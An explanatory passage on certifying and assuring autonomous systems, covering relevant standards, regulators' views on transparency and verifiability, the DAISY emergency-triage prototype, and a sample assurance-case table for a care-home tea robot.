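Certification means that an independent body checks whether a system complies with regulations, usually using published standards. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) found that most standards covered autonomy and uncertainty barely or not at all. Since then, IEEE 7009 (2024) has set out principles for designing autonomous systems that fail safely, and Benjumea and colleagues report that a working group is preparing a related standard on intervening when a machine behaves abnormally. British Standard BS 8611 covers "ethical hazards", meaning possible sources of psychological, social or environmental harm.

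There is no general agreement on how much evidence is enough. In a 2026 report that grew out of a 2024 workshop, Farrell and colleagues describe the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved. In the nuclear sector, the difficulty of demonstrating safety still limits the use of AI. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell report that representatives of the UK's nuclear regulator have co-written principles under which autonomous components "should be as transparent and verifiable as possible". This principle favours explicit rules for high-level decisions but leaves open what proof or test would be sufficient.

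A system needs more than readable rules to be approved. DAISY, a prototype that helps staff assess patients in emergency departments, applies rules specified by clinicians and leaves the final judgement to them. Its designers made its reasoning easy to examine, but according to Farrell and colleagues, DAISY still needs to be evaluated with real patients and accepted by regulators.

Developers often present their evidence as an assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim about a system to the evidence for it. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) describes how proofs can supply some of that evidence. An assurance case for the tea robot might include these claims:

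| Claim | Suitable evidence | Changes that would require new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The controller orders a stop whenever it believes somebody is walking nearby | Model checking | A new rule or priority order |
| The camera detects people in the corridor | Labelled images and trials with residents | A new camera or different lighting |
| The robot stops within 20 centimetres | Physical trials | A heavier tray or a different floor |
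| Situations that nobody listed are rare | Monitoring and incident records | New residents or a new route |

Only the first claim is purely about the rules. If the home replaces the camera, the proof of that claim still holds, but someone has to retest whether the robot can tell a man from a coat stand.
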